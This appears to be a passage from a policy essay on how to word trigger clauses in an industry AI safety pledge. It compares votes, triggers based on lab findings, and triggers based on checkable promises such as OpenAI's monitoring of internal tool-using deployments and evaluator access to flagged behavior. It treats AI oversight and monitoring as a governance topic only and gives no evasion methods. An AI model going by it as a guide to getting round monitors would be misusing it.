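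A vote isn't the best choice in any row. It would come closest if a company openly dropped a clear promise, because every signatory could then see the same facts.

Drafters can make the trigger depend on whether a document exists instead of on what a model can do. For example, it could fire when a lab states that it can't rule out the highest danger level for a model. The organizer could have confirmed this for Astra on 7 August. But the lab would then control the date, and it could avoid the trigger by choosing other words. The signatories would also depend on whoever makes such findings inside the lab. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI moved its biological and cyber risk work into the teams that build the systems. This may improve the analysis, but the people whose findings could fire the trigger would work beside colleagues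 whose project it would interrupt.

A trigger based on conduct works better if it cites a promise that someone can check. Wording such as "safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk" could lead to the same arguments as in July and August. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. A panel could ask whether a particular deployment had a monitor and get a yes or no. Evaluators could help check the answer, since Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as promising Apollo access to its monitoring systems and to the behavior they flag. OpenAI could later revise its monitoring commitment, so the drafters should copy the sentence into the pledge with its date.
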